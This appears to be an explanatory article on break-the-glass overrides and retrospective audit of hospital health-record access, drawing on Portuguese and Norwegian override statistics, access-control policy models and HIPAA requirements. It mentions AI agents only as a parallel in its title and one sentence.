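# Break-the-glass access and after-the-fact audit in electronic health records, and whether the model suits AI agents

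## What is break-the-glass access?

Break-the-glass access is a feature of hospital record systems that lets staff open patient charts that the software guards with a warning or would otherwise withhold. The user usually has to give a reason, and the software marks the access for later review. The name comes from the pane of glass over a fire alarm, as Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) note in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*. Anyone can break the pane, but the damage is visible afterwards.

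Break-the-glass access is part of a wider arrangement in which hospitals let staff open far more records than any one of them needs, and rely on logs and later review to catch snooping. Snooping means opening a record that the system lets you open but that you have no work reason to see. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools, often with a person's or organisation's permissions. Their designers face a similar choice between narrow permission and broad permission with later review.

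### Charts, roles and treatment relationships

An electronic health record (EHR) is the computer system that stores patients' charts and lets staff read and write them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, has described its medical record as a cumulative account that includes surgical, dental, psychiatric, social, and drug and alcohol information. The wider file can include the patient's address, social security number and next of kin.

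Hospitals typically use role-based access to decide who may read a chart. An administrator attaches permissions to roles such as nurse, doctor or billing clerk, and each user gets the permissions of the roles they hold. Roles separate kinds of work well enough but do not separate patients, so a cardiac nurse's role may cover every cardiac chart in the building, including the chart of a neighbour whom other nurses are looking after. *Access Control for Healthcare using Policy Machine* (Pervaiz, Samuel and colleagues, 2009) identifies the threat as authorised insiders who are not treating the patient.

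Least privilege is the principle that a user or program should hold only the permissions its work needs. Applied to health records, it would let staff open a patient's chart only while they have a treatment relationship with the patient, meaning that they are involved in the patient's care. Software cannot observe treatment, so it has to infer the relationship from other information. *Epic's Break the Glass function* (Alley, 2023) gives the rules that decide whether a user opening a protected chart sees a warning at Salem Health, a hospital group in Oregon. No warning appears if the user is the patient's primary care doctor, belongs to the treatment team, has logged in to a department where the patient has an appointment within 30 days either way, or sits at a workstation in the department where the patient currently is. These rules are guesses about who is treating whom, and the two based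 on departments are broad enough to cover staff who may not be treating the patient.

Other systems ask users to declare their relationship to the patient. Marshall University instructs clinic nurses to open charts from the day's schedule where possible, and its software prompts a user who searches for another patient to declare a relationship. In Munson Healthcare's *CareCompass* (2022), a training sheet for nurses, the user picks "Nurse" from a menu, can select every patient on the list at once, and clicks "Establish". The software has no independent evidence that a relationship declared this way exists.

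Writing access rules that match real care more closely takes a lot of work. Becker, a computer scientist at Cambridge, needed 375 formal rules for a complete access policy for the Spine, the English health service's national record system. Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman (2020), in *Controlled BTG*, observe that access rules in practice tend to be either too lax, which defeats least privilege, or too restrictive, which stops people from doing their jobs. Because the rules will sometimes be wrong, break-the-glass lets users override a denial of access.

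### Two functions with one name

Hospitals use the term for two different things, and the screens can look almost identical.

In one form of break-the-glass access, the user overrides a real refusal. São João hospital in Porto introduced this form in 2009 to comply with a Portuguese law on genetic information. Its ethics commission authorised a group of 11 doctors to read reports containing such information. Any other doctor who asked for one saw a notice saying they were not authorised but could go ahead if they gave a reason and answered for it later. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010), in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, counted 385 attempts by users outside the group over 15 weeks. The user broke the glass in 208 of them and turned back in the other 177, mostly by clicking "no" and in 21 cases by closing the browser. The researchers caution that some users may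 have taken the notice for a software error and tried several times in a row, so the 177 is not a reliable count of people deterred from snooping.

The other function is to warn users before they open a record they could open anyway. Hospitals put this warning on the charts of their own employees, of celebrities and sometimes of psychiatric patients. UT Southwestern's *Epic privacy features expand; self-audit tool to undergo maintenance*, a notice to staff at a Texas medical centre, describes a pop-up that asks for a reason and a password but is only a deterrent and does not block access. Eyefinity's *Accessing Restricted Charts*, documentation for eye-care software, cites patient safety as the reason for not blocking users from the charts of high-profile patients. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, treats the warning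 as an optional feature that a hospital can ask its software vendor to switch on.

The two differ in what would happen if the break-the-glass screen were removed. Most doctors at the Porto hospital could no longer read genetic reports, while staff at UT Southwestern would open their colleagues' charts as before, with one fewer interruption. A reviewer can therefore treat an override in Porto as evidence that somebody stepped outside a rule, but a click at UT Southwestern is evidence only that somebody opened a sensitive chart.

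Hospitals can use different break-the-glass functions for the same type of chart. They often protect psychiatric files with only a warning, but a doctor at one hospital, interviewed for the Swiss study *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients?*, said that breaking the glass there meant going beyond one's usual authorisation to open another department's file.

IT departments also use the term for spare emergency accounts. Administrators create powerful accounts in advance, keep the passwords somewhere such as a sealed envelope or a glass cabinet, watch for any use, and clean up afterwards (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009, *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*). These accounts are useful when the normal log-in has failed or nobody with the right permissions is available. They give whoever holds the password wide powers over a system, whereas the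 two functions above let a known user open a particular chart. The risks include loss or theft of the password.

### One override from start to finish

Suppose an ambulance brings an unconscious man to an emergency department. His driving licence gives his name. The doctor on duty has never treated him and he is not on her patient list, but she needs to know what medicines he takes and whether he has allergies.

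*Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*, a procedure from the British patient-record service Patients Know Best, covers this case. The doctor searches her organisation's patient list, clicks on the man's name and then on "Ask for access", and selects the option for emergency access for the patient's safety. She then sees a message that the function is only for emergencies and that the audit trail will show what she has done. She clicks "Next" and the record opens. She keeps access until she next logs out, and the software does not add the man to her team's patients.

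The organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every break-the-glass access by its staff. If the patient has registered with the service, he gets an email about the access, which he can read once he recovers, and his access log shows who broke the glass.

Other systems differ in nearly all of these details. At Virtua Health in New Jersey, users who open the chart of a fellow staff member must enter a reason and log in again, according to *Virtua Introduces Break the Glass Initiative* (2022). The second log-in gives some assurance that the user is the person named in the log. The warning then does not return for seven days. In Australia's national record system, where patients can lock their records with a code, an override lasts five days and covers the doctor's whole organisation, according to *My Health Record emergency access function* by the Office of the Australian Information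 Commissioner (OAIC). Documents that the patient has hidden or deleted remain unavailable. Tasali and colleagues object to fixed periods because staff forget them in a crisis and may lose access halfway through treatment. In their design, the override lasts until a clinician ends it.

Who reviews the access also varies. In Porto, each user's superior received a weekly email summarising the attempts and could ask for a justification or start disciplinary action. In Australia, the agency that runs the national system gets an automatic notice and may ask the organisation to explain. The patient's access history shows the override, but patients get an email or text message only if they have asked for one.

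### What the log entry contains

The audit log records who opened which chart, when, from where and what they did. HL7 writes standards for health software, and its *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* sets out the minimum record for an override. The system must create an entry every time someone gains extraordinary access, and the entry must capture seven things. The entry below is invented and follows the doctor in the example.

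| Field | Invented entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 March 2026, 03:12:47 | When the doctor confirmed the override |
| Organisation | Northgate Hospital | The body that employs the user and has to account for the access |
| System | EHR-2 | The computer system that released the chart |
| User | u48213, emergency doctor | The account behind the access, and its role |
| Patient | 7730194 | Whose chart it was |
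| Event | Break-the-glass, access granted | The action that triggered the entry |
| Location | 10.14.7.22 | The network address of the workstation |
| Reason | OVRER; "unconscious, no history available" | The user's stated justification, as a code and in her own words |
| Access ends | At log-out | How long the override lasts |
| Alert | Privacy office, 03:12:49 | Who received notice, and when |

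HL7's seven items are the organisation, the user, the system, the event, the time, the network address and the reason. The table adds rows for the patient, the end of access and the alert, which a reviewer would also want. HL7 requires the system to capture the user's identity only "if known". An entry without it still proves that someone opened a chart, but attribution, or establishing who performed a logged action, then depends on other evidence.

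OVRER is HL7's code for an emergency treatment override. ART-DECOR's *ActConsentInformationAccessOverrideReason* (2011), an entry in an online catalogue of health codes, lists three alternatives: professional judgment, public safety and the safety of a third party. Codes make entries easy to count and compare, but they also make it easy to give a reason without much thought. Urgency was the most common justification in Porto, and Farinha and colleagues concluded that the option needed more detail to be useful.

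Not every log has a field for the user's reason for opening a chart. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VistA Audit Solution (VAS) User Guide* (2026) describes a general log of access to patient data across about 130 separate record systems. An entry can have 16 fields, including the user's job title, the menu option they used and the old and new values of anything they changed, but none for why they opened the chart. The department's systems produced about 40 million entries on a single day in June 2025. A privacy officer can search the log by patient or by user, though a new entry normally takes two to four hours to arrive. An override entry is valuable partly because it stands out from these routine entries, and partly because it includes a stated reason that someone can check.

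HL7's rule covers only successful access. The Porto system also recorded users who saw the notice and turned back, which made it possible to count the 177 who did.

### Permit, deny, and permit with obligations

An ordinary access policy either permits or denies a request. *How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) adds a third outcome to role-based access, called BTG (break the glass). This outcome is permission with obligations, such as requiring the user to state a reason, the software to notify someone, and a reviewer to examine the access later.

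Brucker and Petritsch build this on an ordering of policies by strictness. Policy *p* refines policy *q*, written *p* ⊑ *q*, if everything that *p* allows is also allowed by *q*. Call the hospital's everyday policy *p*<sub>reg</sub>. An emergency level is then any policy looser than the everyday one, that is, any *p* for which *p*<sub>reg</sub> ⊑ *p* and *p* ≠ *p*<sub>reg</sub>. Authorised people can switch levels on and off, and each level can have its own obligations. A request has three possible results:

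- permit, if *p*<sub>reg</sub> allows it;
- permit with the obligations of level *ℓ*, if *p*<sub>reg</sub> denies it and *ℓ* is the active level closest to *p*<sub>reg</sub> that allows it;
- deny, if no active policy allows it.

In one worked example, the everyday policy lets only the patient who owns a medical record access it. A low emergency level lets any user read any record if the user confirms the override and the software logs it. During a major disaster, a hospital could activate a level that skips the confirmation. The software always checks the everyday policy first, so activating an emergency level cannot take away a right that someone already had.

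This approach is more precise than a spare account because the exception applies to a single permission, such as reading a record, rather than a whole set of permissions. The obligations also become part of the access decision, so the software must deny the request if it cannot fulfil them. Tasali and colleagues reject this rule for medicine, where a fault in the logging service could keep a doctor out of a dying patient's chart. Their model grants access anyway and moves the system into a state they call uncontrolled, which requires heavier review afterwards, up to a full manual audit. The drawback is that the accesses with the poorest records are the ones that most need checking.

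The same scheme can include a warning screen, since a hospital can attach obligations to everyday permissions as well as emergency ones. VistA, the veterans' record system, has had a graded version for decades. According to WorldVistA's *Security/Sensitive Record access* (2000), an ordinary chart opens with no message. For a sensitive chart, the system shows a warning and logs the access if the patient is currently in hospital or the user holds a special clearance. If neither is true, the user must also click to continue, and the software can then send a message about the access. Sites can also block users from opening their own records.

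That refusal has a counterpart in the work of Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues (2010), in *Access Control for Smarter Healthcare Using Policy Spaces*, who were worried that an override available for everything is a back door. They divide the rules into four groups, which they call policy spaces, and the software checks a request against them in order:

1. Denied accesses, which no emergency can justify. Clinical staff may not read payment data, for instance, or alter their own children's records.
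2. Authorised accesses, the normal run of work.
3. Planned exceptions, which apply in conditions that the hospital has foreseen. A nurse on duty may read the chart of a patient who is not hers in an emergency, after filling in a privacy form.
4. Unplanned exceptions, which catch everything left over. Outside an emergency the software refuses. In an emergency it breaks the glass, logs the access and notifies a supervisor.

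Only the last group is break-the-glass access in the full sense, and the aim is to keep it small. Ardagna and colleagues give the example of a four-year-old boy whose injuries make a doctor suspect abuse. A police officer gets the boy's records under a planned exception that requires notice to the hospital. No rule covers the social worker, so she has to break the glass. The supervisor who reviews her access sees that social workers will always need such records in abuse cases, and can write a planned exception for future cases. If the review had instead found an employee selling patients' details to an insurer, the supervisor could have started dismissal proceedings and added a rule to the denied group.

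In this model, review is therefore also a way to correct the rules. A Norwegian study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* suggests how much correction a hospital's rules may need. It found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that roughly 45% of users had done so. When overrides are this common, a reviewer can infer very little about any single access from the fact that someone used one.

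The model depends on the emergency being recorded in the software, and in the example it is recorded only because the doctor has changed the boy's status. Ardagna and colleagues call logging and auditing unplanned exceptions palliative, because confidentiality can be breached before anyone can respond.

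## Why do hospitals let staff in first and review later?

Hospitals let staff in first mainly because nobody can predict who will need which chart, and refusing someone who needs access can injure a patient. They also do it because narrow permissions take a lot of work to write and keep up to date.

### Unpredictable care and the cost of a refusal

In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access control, Hystad (2014) describes how doctors often change a patient's diagnosis, sometimes several times, before they find the real problem. Tests and treatment change with the diagnosis, and the patient moves back and forth between departments. Each move brings in staff whom no administrator could have listed on the day of admission. Some of them need the chart after the patient has gone home, for instance to check a late test result or print a letter for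 the family doctor.

Refusing staff access to a record they need can lead to wasted work or serious injury. *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems* points out that even a temporary lack of data may leave doctors unable to diagnose a patient correctly or force them to repeat examinations. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, wrongly blocking access can worsen a patient's condition and even lead to death.

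Surveys suggest that access rules often interfere with hospital work, though they did not measure how many patients are harmed as a result. According to Hystad, Andresen and Aasland surveyed 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in 2008, and 26.5% said that missing access had kept them from doing parts of their job. In a later study by Faxvaag and colleagues, 37% of 206 hospital staff said they had put off work, and 25% said they had not looked at a patient's chart before giving care. The researchers linked both habits to access control but could not explain them. Slow log-ins may be part of the reason.

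Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that clinicians must be able to bypass access control in emergencies and other unexpected situations, because in a crisis the availability of information matters more than privacy. Hystad, drawing on the same thesis, notes that health care systems allow access when in doubt, while most other safety-critical systems, such as those for railway signalling, nuclear control, air traffic and banking, refuse. This difference makes sense because a train stopped at a red signal is late but safe, whereas a doctor who cannot look up an unconscious patient's allergies still has to treat the patient.

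Emergencies do not explain all of the breadth. In 2008 the Norwegian data protection authority reported that hospitals defended wide access by arguing that logs protected privacy well enough and that working out what each user needed would be too big a job. The Norwegian Board of Health Supervision inspected the Bergen hospital trust together with the authority. In Hystad's summary, the Board found that hospitals arranged access around the information staff needed, with little regard for patients' wish for discretion, and around whatever was technically easy. They also made access wide so that staff would not have to use overrides.

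### Optimistic security

Security researchers have come to treat an unnecessary refusal as a failure. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that security systems rarely account for the risk of not granting access, and proposed an alternative that became known as optimistic security. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, liken too little access to a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable.

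Povey gives the example of an office worker who comes in early to meet a deadline and cannot print because somebody has changed the printer's settings. Only the administrator may edit the settings file, and the administrator cannot be found. Povey divides users' actions into three kinds: legitimate actions, which the rules allow; dangerous actions, which the rules forbid; and questionable actions, which require privileges the user does not normally hold but may be justified. Editing the printer file is questionable, but an ordinary, "pessimistic" system blocks it along with everything else that nobody has explicitly authorised.

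An optimistic system refuses only dangerous actions. It permits questionable ones and records them, and an administrator decides afterwards whether they were reasonable. If they were not, the administrator can reverse the change, explain the mistake to the user, punish the user or withdraw the privilege for the future. Povey makes three assumptions about any organisation that works this way:

1. Users generally behave appropriately.
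2. They need to take questionable actions only infrequently.
3. An administrator can recover from actions that damage the system.

Trustworthy users and rare exceptions keep the number of bad outcomes low, and recovery keeps each of them cheap.

Povey adds technical rules to ensure that recovery is possible. An administrator must certify that every procedure has a counterpart that returns the data to a valid state, and the system must refuse to run any procedure without one. The system must also verify who each user is and let users run only the procedures an administrator has authorised for them. Every action must go into a log that users can add to but not alter, with enough detail to reconstruct and undo the action. Povey built a prototype for the Solaris operating system that logged what users did and could restore the files they had changed.

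Povey says the optimistic approach may be worth the risk in health care, because the work is collaborative and urgent, and that hospitals could "clean up the mess later". In accounting, by contrast, the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit.

This advice fits writing in a chart better than reading one. A hospital can correct a wrong blood group if someone notices in time, but it can't make a nurse forget what they read about a neighbour's abortion. Povey's model extends one by Clark and Wilson, who held that commercial systems exist mainly to keep data correct and military systems mainly to keep it secret. Snooping is a breach of secrecy, so a hospital that adopts optimistic security for reading has to do without the undo step. It can still punish the person, withdraw their access and hope that the prospect of review deters others.

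### When does permitting beat refusing?

A little algebra shows what the case for broad access depends on. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Take the requests that a hospital's everyday rules do not settle. Let *q* be the share of them that are illegitimate, *L* the loss from refusing a legitimate request, *H* the harm from granting an illegitimate one, and *c* the cost of reviewing one access. If the hospital refuses every request, it loses *L* on each legitimate one, or (1 − *q*)*L* per request on average. If it permits and reviews every request, it suffers *H* on each illegitimate one and pays for the review, or *qH* + *c* per request. Permitting is therefore better when

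(1 − *q*)*L* > *qH* + *c*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *H* is 500 and *c* is 1, so a successful snoop does five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If 1% of requests are illegitimate, the expected loss per request is 99 from refusing and 6 from permitting, so the hospital should permit. If 20% are illegitimate, the expected loss is 80 from refusing and 101 from permitting, so it should refuse. The break-even point is *q* = (*L* − *c*)/(*L* + *H*), which is 16.5% here.

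The result depends heavily on *L*. In an emergency department, *L* may be very large. For a clerk who could get the same information by phoning the ward, it may be only 5, and refusing access then has a lower expected loss than allowing it (4.95 versus 6), even at *q* = 1%. So emergencies do not justify giving everyone in the hospital the same broad access.

Nobody knows *q* with any precision. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 17.6% of respondents admitted having read a chart at least once out of curiosity or for some other reason they could not defend professionally. The share of requests made for such reasons is probably far lower, since even staff who snoop open most charts for work.

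The model also treats *q* as fixed. If a hospital skips the review, *c* falls to zero and permitting looks even better in the model, but *q* may rise once staff realise that nobody is checking. The model leaves out the possibility that logging can discourage legitimate use. In the same survey, 5.1% said that they had at least once not read something they should have read, because the log would show that they had looked.

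### How often staff override the rules

Staff in Norwegian hospitals constantly stepped outside the access rules, although Povey had assumed that users would seldom need to. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. They wanted to learn why staff used overrides and which of those needs ordinary rules could meet. They concluded that overrides were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons recorded in it came from a fixed menu or were uninformative.

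Hystad reports what appears to be the same analysis from Røstad's thesis, and says it covered one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. According to Hystad, staff used the ordinary override 54,096 times, or 17% of all chart openings, and a separate emergency override 67 times, or 0.07%. These percentages cannot be shares of the same total, because the first implies about 318,000 openings and the second about 96,000. The two counts are probably numbers of patients rather than overrides. This would fit the Norwegian study mentioned earlier, in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, since 54,096 is 54% of 100,000 and 67 is 0.07%. If so, staff used the ordinary override for about 17% of openings and on the charts of roughly half the patients, and used the emergency override on the charts of fewer than one patient in a thousand.

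In 2008, Engum reported a similar rate from a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where staff used overrides for about 15% of all the documents they opened. A third of the people who overrode most often did not consciously choose a reason from the menu. In interviews with 17 heavy users, about half called the override irritating, and the rest said you get used to it.

Hystad's own counts come from the Sørlandet hospital trust in southern Norway, which uses a record system called DIPS. The system opens a chart automatically in any of 16 situations, for example if the patient is staying in the user's department, has an appointment there or is on the operating list. If none of these applies, users can open the chart by picking a reason from a menu, which is known as green-light access. Blue-light access is for emergencies, and the user has to type an explanation.

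In August and September 2013, staff at the trust overrode the rules 33,577 times. Only 180 of these overrides, about three a day, were for emergencies.

| Reason chosen | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Inquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
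| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Other non-emergency reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |
| Emergency (blue light) | 180 | 0.5% |

Many of the people who overrode most often had office jobs. Over the two months, the trust's 115 administrative officers averaged 43 overrides each and its 588 secretaries averaged 19.9, compared with 7.6 for senior doctors and 7 for doctors in training. At those rates, secretaries made about 11,700 of the overrides and doctors about 5,400. Nurses were the largest group on the system, but they were not among the 12 job titles with the highest averages.

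The trust's 6,576 users averaged only two or three overrides each a month, but that adds up to about 550 entries a day to review. Hystad also asked a panel of users to rank their problems with the system. They ranked the shortage of automatic rules first and the shortage of menu options that matched their actual reasons for opening the chart second, although agreement within the panel was weak.

Overrides can be much rarer when a hospital restricts only a narrow class of records. *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (Ferreira, 2010) covers eight months of the Porto hospital's restriction on genetic reports, including the first 15 weeks, which Farinha and colleagues had already described. Doctors outside the authorised group broke the glass 562 times and turned back 448 times. That is about 16 overrides a week, few enough for someone to read the weekly email carefully.

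Ferreira also breaks down the reasons doctors gave. They claimed urgency in 232 cases, chose an option saying they should belong to the authorised group in 146, and wrote their own reason in the other 184. In 44 of those 184 cases, the doctor claimed to be the patient's attending doctor, in 30 to have ordered the test, and in 19 to belong to the group already. If the doctors were telling the truth, at least 239 of the 562 overrides happened because the list of 11 authorised doctors was too short or out of date. Ferreira left a thorough analysis of the justifications for future work, so the figures do not show how many overrides were improper.

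In Porto, according to Ferreira, doctors outside the group opened the equivalent of 25% of the genetic reports on file when there was no warning, and 14% in the same months of the following year, when there was one. But the number of reports had roughly doubled, from 1,909 to 3,979, so the number of openings rose from about 480 to 562. Ferreira also says that 44 of those who turned back clicked "no" and 404 closed the browser. These two labels have probably been swapped, because 156 had already clicked "no" in the first 15 weeks.

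Today's rates may be quite different, because all of these counts are more than ten years old and the hospitals in central Norway were planning in 2014 to replace their record system.

### What a high count means

One reading of the Norwegian figures is that nobody can write rules that predict who will need a chart. Røstad found six common needs missing from the menu of reasons in central Norway: referrals, sending records to another hospital, questions from patients or relatives, requests from insurers and lawyers, outpatient visits, and patients who were on the ward but not correctly registered. A hospital can easily foresee these categories, but it cannot foresee which secretary will answer a call about which patient.

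A better menu of reasons makes the stated reason more accurate, but the user still has to override the rules. DIPS has reasons corresponding to four of Røstad's six, and staff at Sørlandet still overrode the rules more than 16,000 times a month. To reduce overrides, a hospital has to turn the recurring reasons into everyday permissions. Røstad and Edsberg thought the logs could be very useful for learning how to reduce the need for overrides, if hospitals recorded accesses in a more structured and detailed way.

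The same figures also show how overrides lose their value as a signal when staff use them often. Rikshospitalet's staff opened charts more than a million times in October 2010, far too many to check by hand, so Norwegian hospitals often reviewed only the overrides. If overrides make up around 15% of openings, there are still about 150,000 to review each month. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit all its override logs, and that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

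Suppose that ten of the overrides at Sørlandet in an average month were snooping. A reviewer picking entries at random would have to read nearly 1,700 for each case of snooping found. If staff had overridden the rules only in emergencies, about 90 times a month, and those overrides included the same ten cases, the reviewer would have to read about nine for each. Software can choose entries better than a random draw, but it too has less useful information when staff select a reason out of habit.

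Wider everyday permissions would make the remaining overrides more informative, but more people would then open charts without giving a reason. Sørlandet did this to some extent, giving staff wider access than it had first intended, partly for patient safety and partly because staff found overrides cumbersome.

Another remedy is to keep emergencies separate, as DIPS does with its blue light. Under the Norwegian code of conduct for information security in health care, hospitals should follow up every emergency override as an incident, and at three a day Sørlandet could plausibly do that. But a snooper doesn't need to claim an emergency, because green-light access also opens the chart. "Quality assurance" is the most common reason on the list, so another entry under it will not stand out.

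### Broad access without the review

The case for letting staff in first assumes that somebody reviews their access afterwards. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, an inquiry by Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen), examined whether four large hospital trusts, in Oslo, Bergen, Trondheim and northern Norway, were doing this. The auditors sent their draft report to the health ministry in June 2014.

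All four trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, but none carried out systematic checks on its own initiative. Patients had requested most of the few checks the trusts made. The auditors concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether a trust discovered snooping.

The override records were also unreliable. The menus of reasons did not match the situations staff worked in, and the software accepted any word or character as an explanation, so reviewers had little basis for judging whether staff had needed the access. At two of the trusts, staff had borrowed each other's user names and passwords, and in those cases the log recorded the wrong person. At the northern trust, one person's override let other employees read the chart for 24 hours without an override of their own.

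Everyday access was wide as well. Managers assigned roles with little assessment of what access each employee needed, and three of the four trusts gave staff access to records across both general medicine and psychiatric or addiction care. In the trusts that used DIPS, employees could see a patient's admissions, outpatient visits and referrals, including psychiatric ones, without opening the chart.

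The health ministry did not defend this situation. It said that wide access depends on good logging and working checks, and the minister accepted the auditors' recommendations. The Norwegian data protection authority had criticised both the breadth of access and the weakness of the checks after its inspections between 2005 and 2008. The auditors' inquiry is strong evidence that hospitals can allow wide access for years while neglecting to review it. This neglect is to be expected, because staff complain at once when the software refuses them access, but nobody on the ward notices when a review does not take place.

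### Blanket warnings on employees' charts

A break-the-glass warning slows down legitimate users even if it blocks nobody, because they all have to click through it. The AMA makes this argument about hospitals that put the warning on the charts of all their employees and the employees' immediate families. Many people who work for a health system are also its patients, so the clinicians who treat them see the warning repeatedly and lose time they could spend with patients. The AMA advises hospitals to turn on the warning only for employees who ask for it.

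The earlier model can be extended to a warning that lets every user open the chart anyway. Suppose the warning delays each legitimate user, which does harm *d*, and turns away a share *s* of the illegitimate ones. The warning is worth having when *sqH* > (1 − *q*)*d*. If *H* is 500, *q* is 1% and half of the snoopers turn back, *d* has to be below about 2.5, on a scale where the harm of a wrongful refusal is 100. A few seconds' delay probably does much less harm than that, so on these numbers the AMA's advice looks wrong. If the warning turned away only one snooper in a hundred, *d* would have to be below about 0.05, and the advice would look sensible.

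The AMA does not estimate how much time clinicians lose to a blanket warning or how much snooping it prevents, so its advice rests on a judgment about both. It also represents doctors, who have to click through the warnings. Colleagues' charts are an obvious temptation, and an employee who doesn't know that patients can request a warning won't ask for one. On the other hand, warnings that appear only on request are rarer, so staff are less likely to click through them out of habit, and a reviewer who sees an override knows that the patient had asked for extra protection.

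The AMA sees a use for break-the-glass when clinicians outside the health system, such as those in another hospital's emergency department, want to open a restricted record. They would have to document a clinical reason first.

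## What does the law require of hospitals that work this way?

American, European and British law all require hospitals to limit who can open patient charts and to be able to check afterwards who did. The laws differ in how broad the initial access may be.

### United States

The main federal law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued a Privacy Rule, which covers when hospitals may use and share patient information, and a Security Rule, which covers how they must protect that information in electronic form. Neither rule mentions break-the-glass access by name.

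The Privacy Rule limits access mainly through the minimum-necessary standard. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to limit the information they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose. The standard does not apply to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or to a provider's requests for information for treatment.

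This exception applies when information is disclosed to another organisation, but not when it is used within the same one. If an emergency doctor asks another hospital for an unconscious man's chart, the exception covers both the request and the reply. If she opens his chart in her own hospital's system, HIPAA treats that as a use, and HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care* confirms that uses for treatment are not exempt.

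The law lets hospitals give clinicians very wide access to medical records. The federal regulation *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR) requires a hospital to identify which people or classes of people in its workforce need access, to which categories of information, and on what conditions. The hospital must make reasonable efforts to hold them to those limits, and may let them use an entire medical record only if it can specifically justify it. But HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* gives the example of a policy that lets doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record as needed. The hospital has to put the policy and its justification in writing, but nobody has to review each use.

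The standard therefore limits access mostly by role. A hospital has to consider whether its billing clerks need psychiatric notes, but it can comply even if a cardiac nurse can open every cardiac chart in the building. The nurse would still break the rules by reading a neighbour's chart out of curiosity, because the policy permits access for treatment.

The Security Rule consists of standards, which every hospital must meet, and more detailed specifications, some of which are "required" and others "addressable". A hospital must adopt an addressable specification if it is reasonable and appropriate for that hospital. Otherwise, the hospital must document why it is not and adopt an equivalent measure, if a reasonable one exists. The table below lists the most relevant duties, from eCFR's *Security and Privacy* and *Technical safeguards*.

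| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| Give staff appropriate access and keep out those without access rights | Standard |
| Have procedures for granting access | Addressable |
| Document, review and modify each user's access rights | Addressable |
| Give each user a unique name or number | Required |
| Have a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency | Required |
| Record and examine activity in systems that hold patient information | Standard |
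| Regularly review audit logs, access reports and incident reports | Required |
| Apply appropriate sanctions to staff who break the security policies | Required |

Hospitals thus have less discretion over reviewing access than over how they grant it. They must still limit access, because the standard on appropriate access applies to all of them. The Privacy Rule, also in the eCFR, separately requires them to sanction staff who break privacy policies.

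The Security Rule does not define "regularly." Hospitals may consider their size, technical capabilities, costs and risks when choosing measures, so a hospital that checks a well-chosen sample of its log could argue that it complies. The four Norwegian trusts that had written procedures but made no systematic checks of their own would have had a much weaker case.

The duty to have an emergency access procedure comes closest to requiring break-the-glass, but the rule does not define an emergency or prescribe a method. An override that opens a locked chart could satisfy it, and perhaps so could a spare account in a sealed envelope, but a screen that only warns users could not. The AMA notes that the Privacy Rule does not specifically require hospitals to put break-the-glass on the records of all employees or their families. It also advises hospitals to check state law and the separate federal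 restrictions on records about substance use.

The access-control standard covers software as well as people. A hospital must allow access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights.

### The pending revision of the Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS published a proposal for a stricter Security Rule that would make nearly all addressable specifications compulsory, including those on granting and reviewing access rights.

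The proposal is still not law in December 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it under "long term actions". LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, says agencies use that label when they expect no regulatory action within 12 months. The July date is only an estimate, as the law firm Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027* points out, and hospitals must follow the existing rule in the meantime.

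The proposal has met strong opposition. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, reports that a coalition of more than 100 health care organisations asked the department in December 2025 to withdraw it. Software vendors were still disputing the details in November 2026. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposal would hold hospitals to "authoritative" standards for encryption and passwords without naming any.

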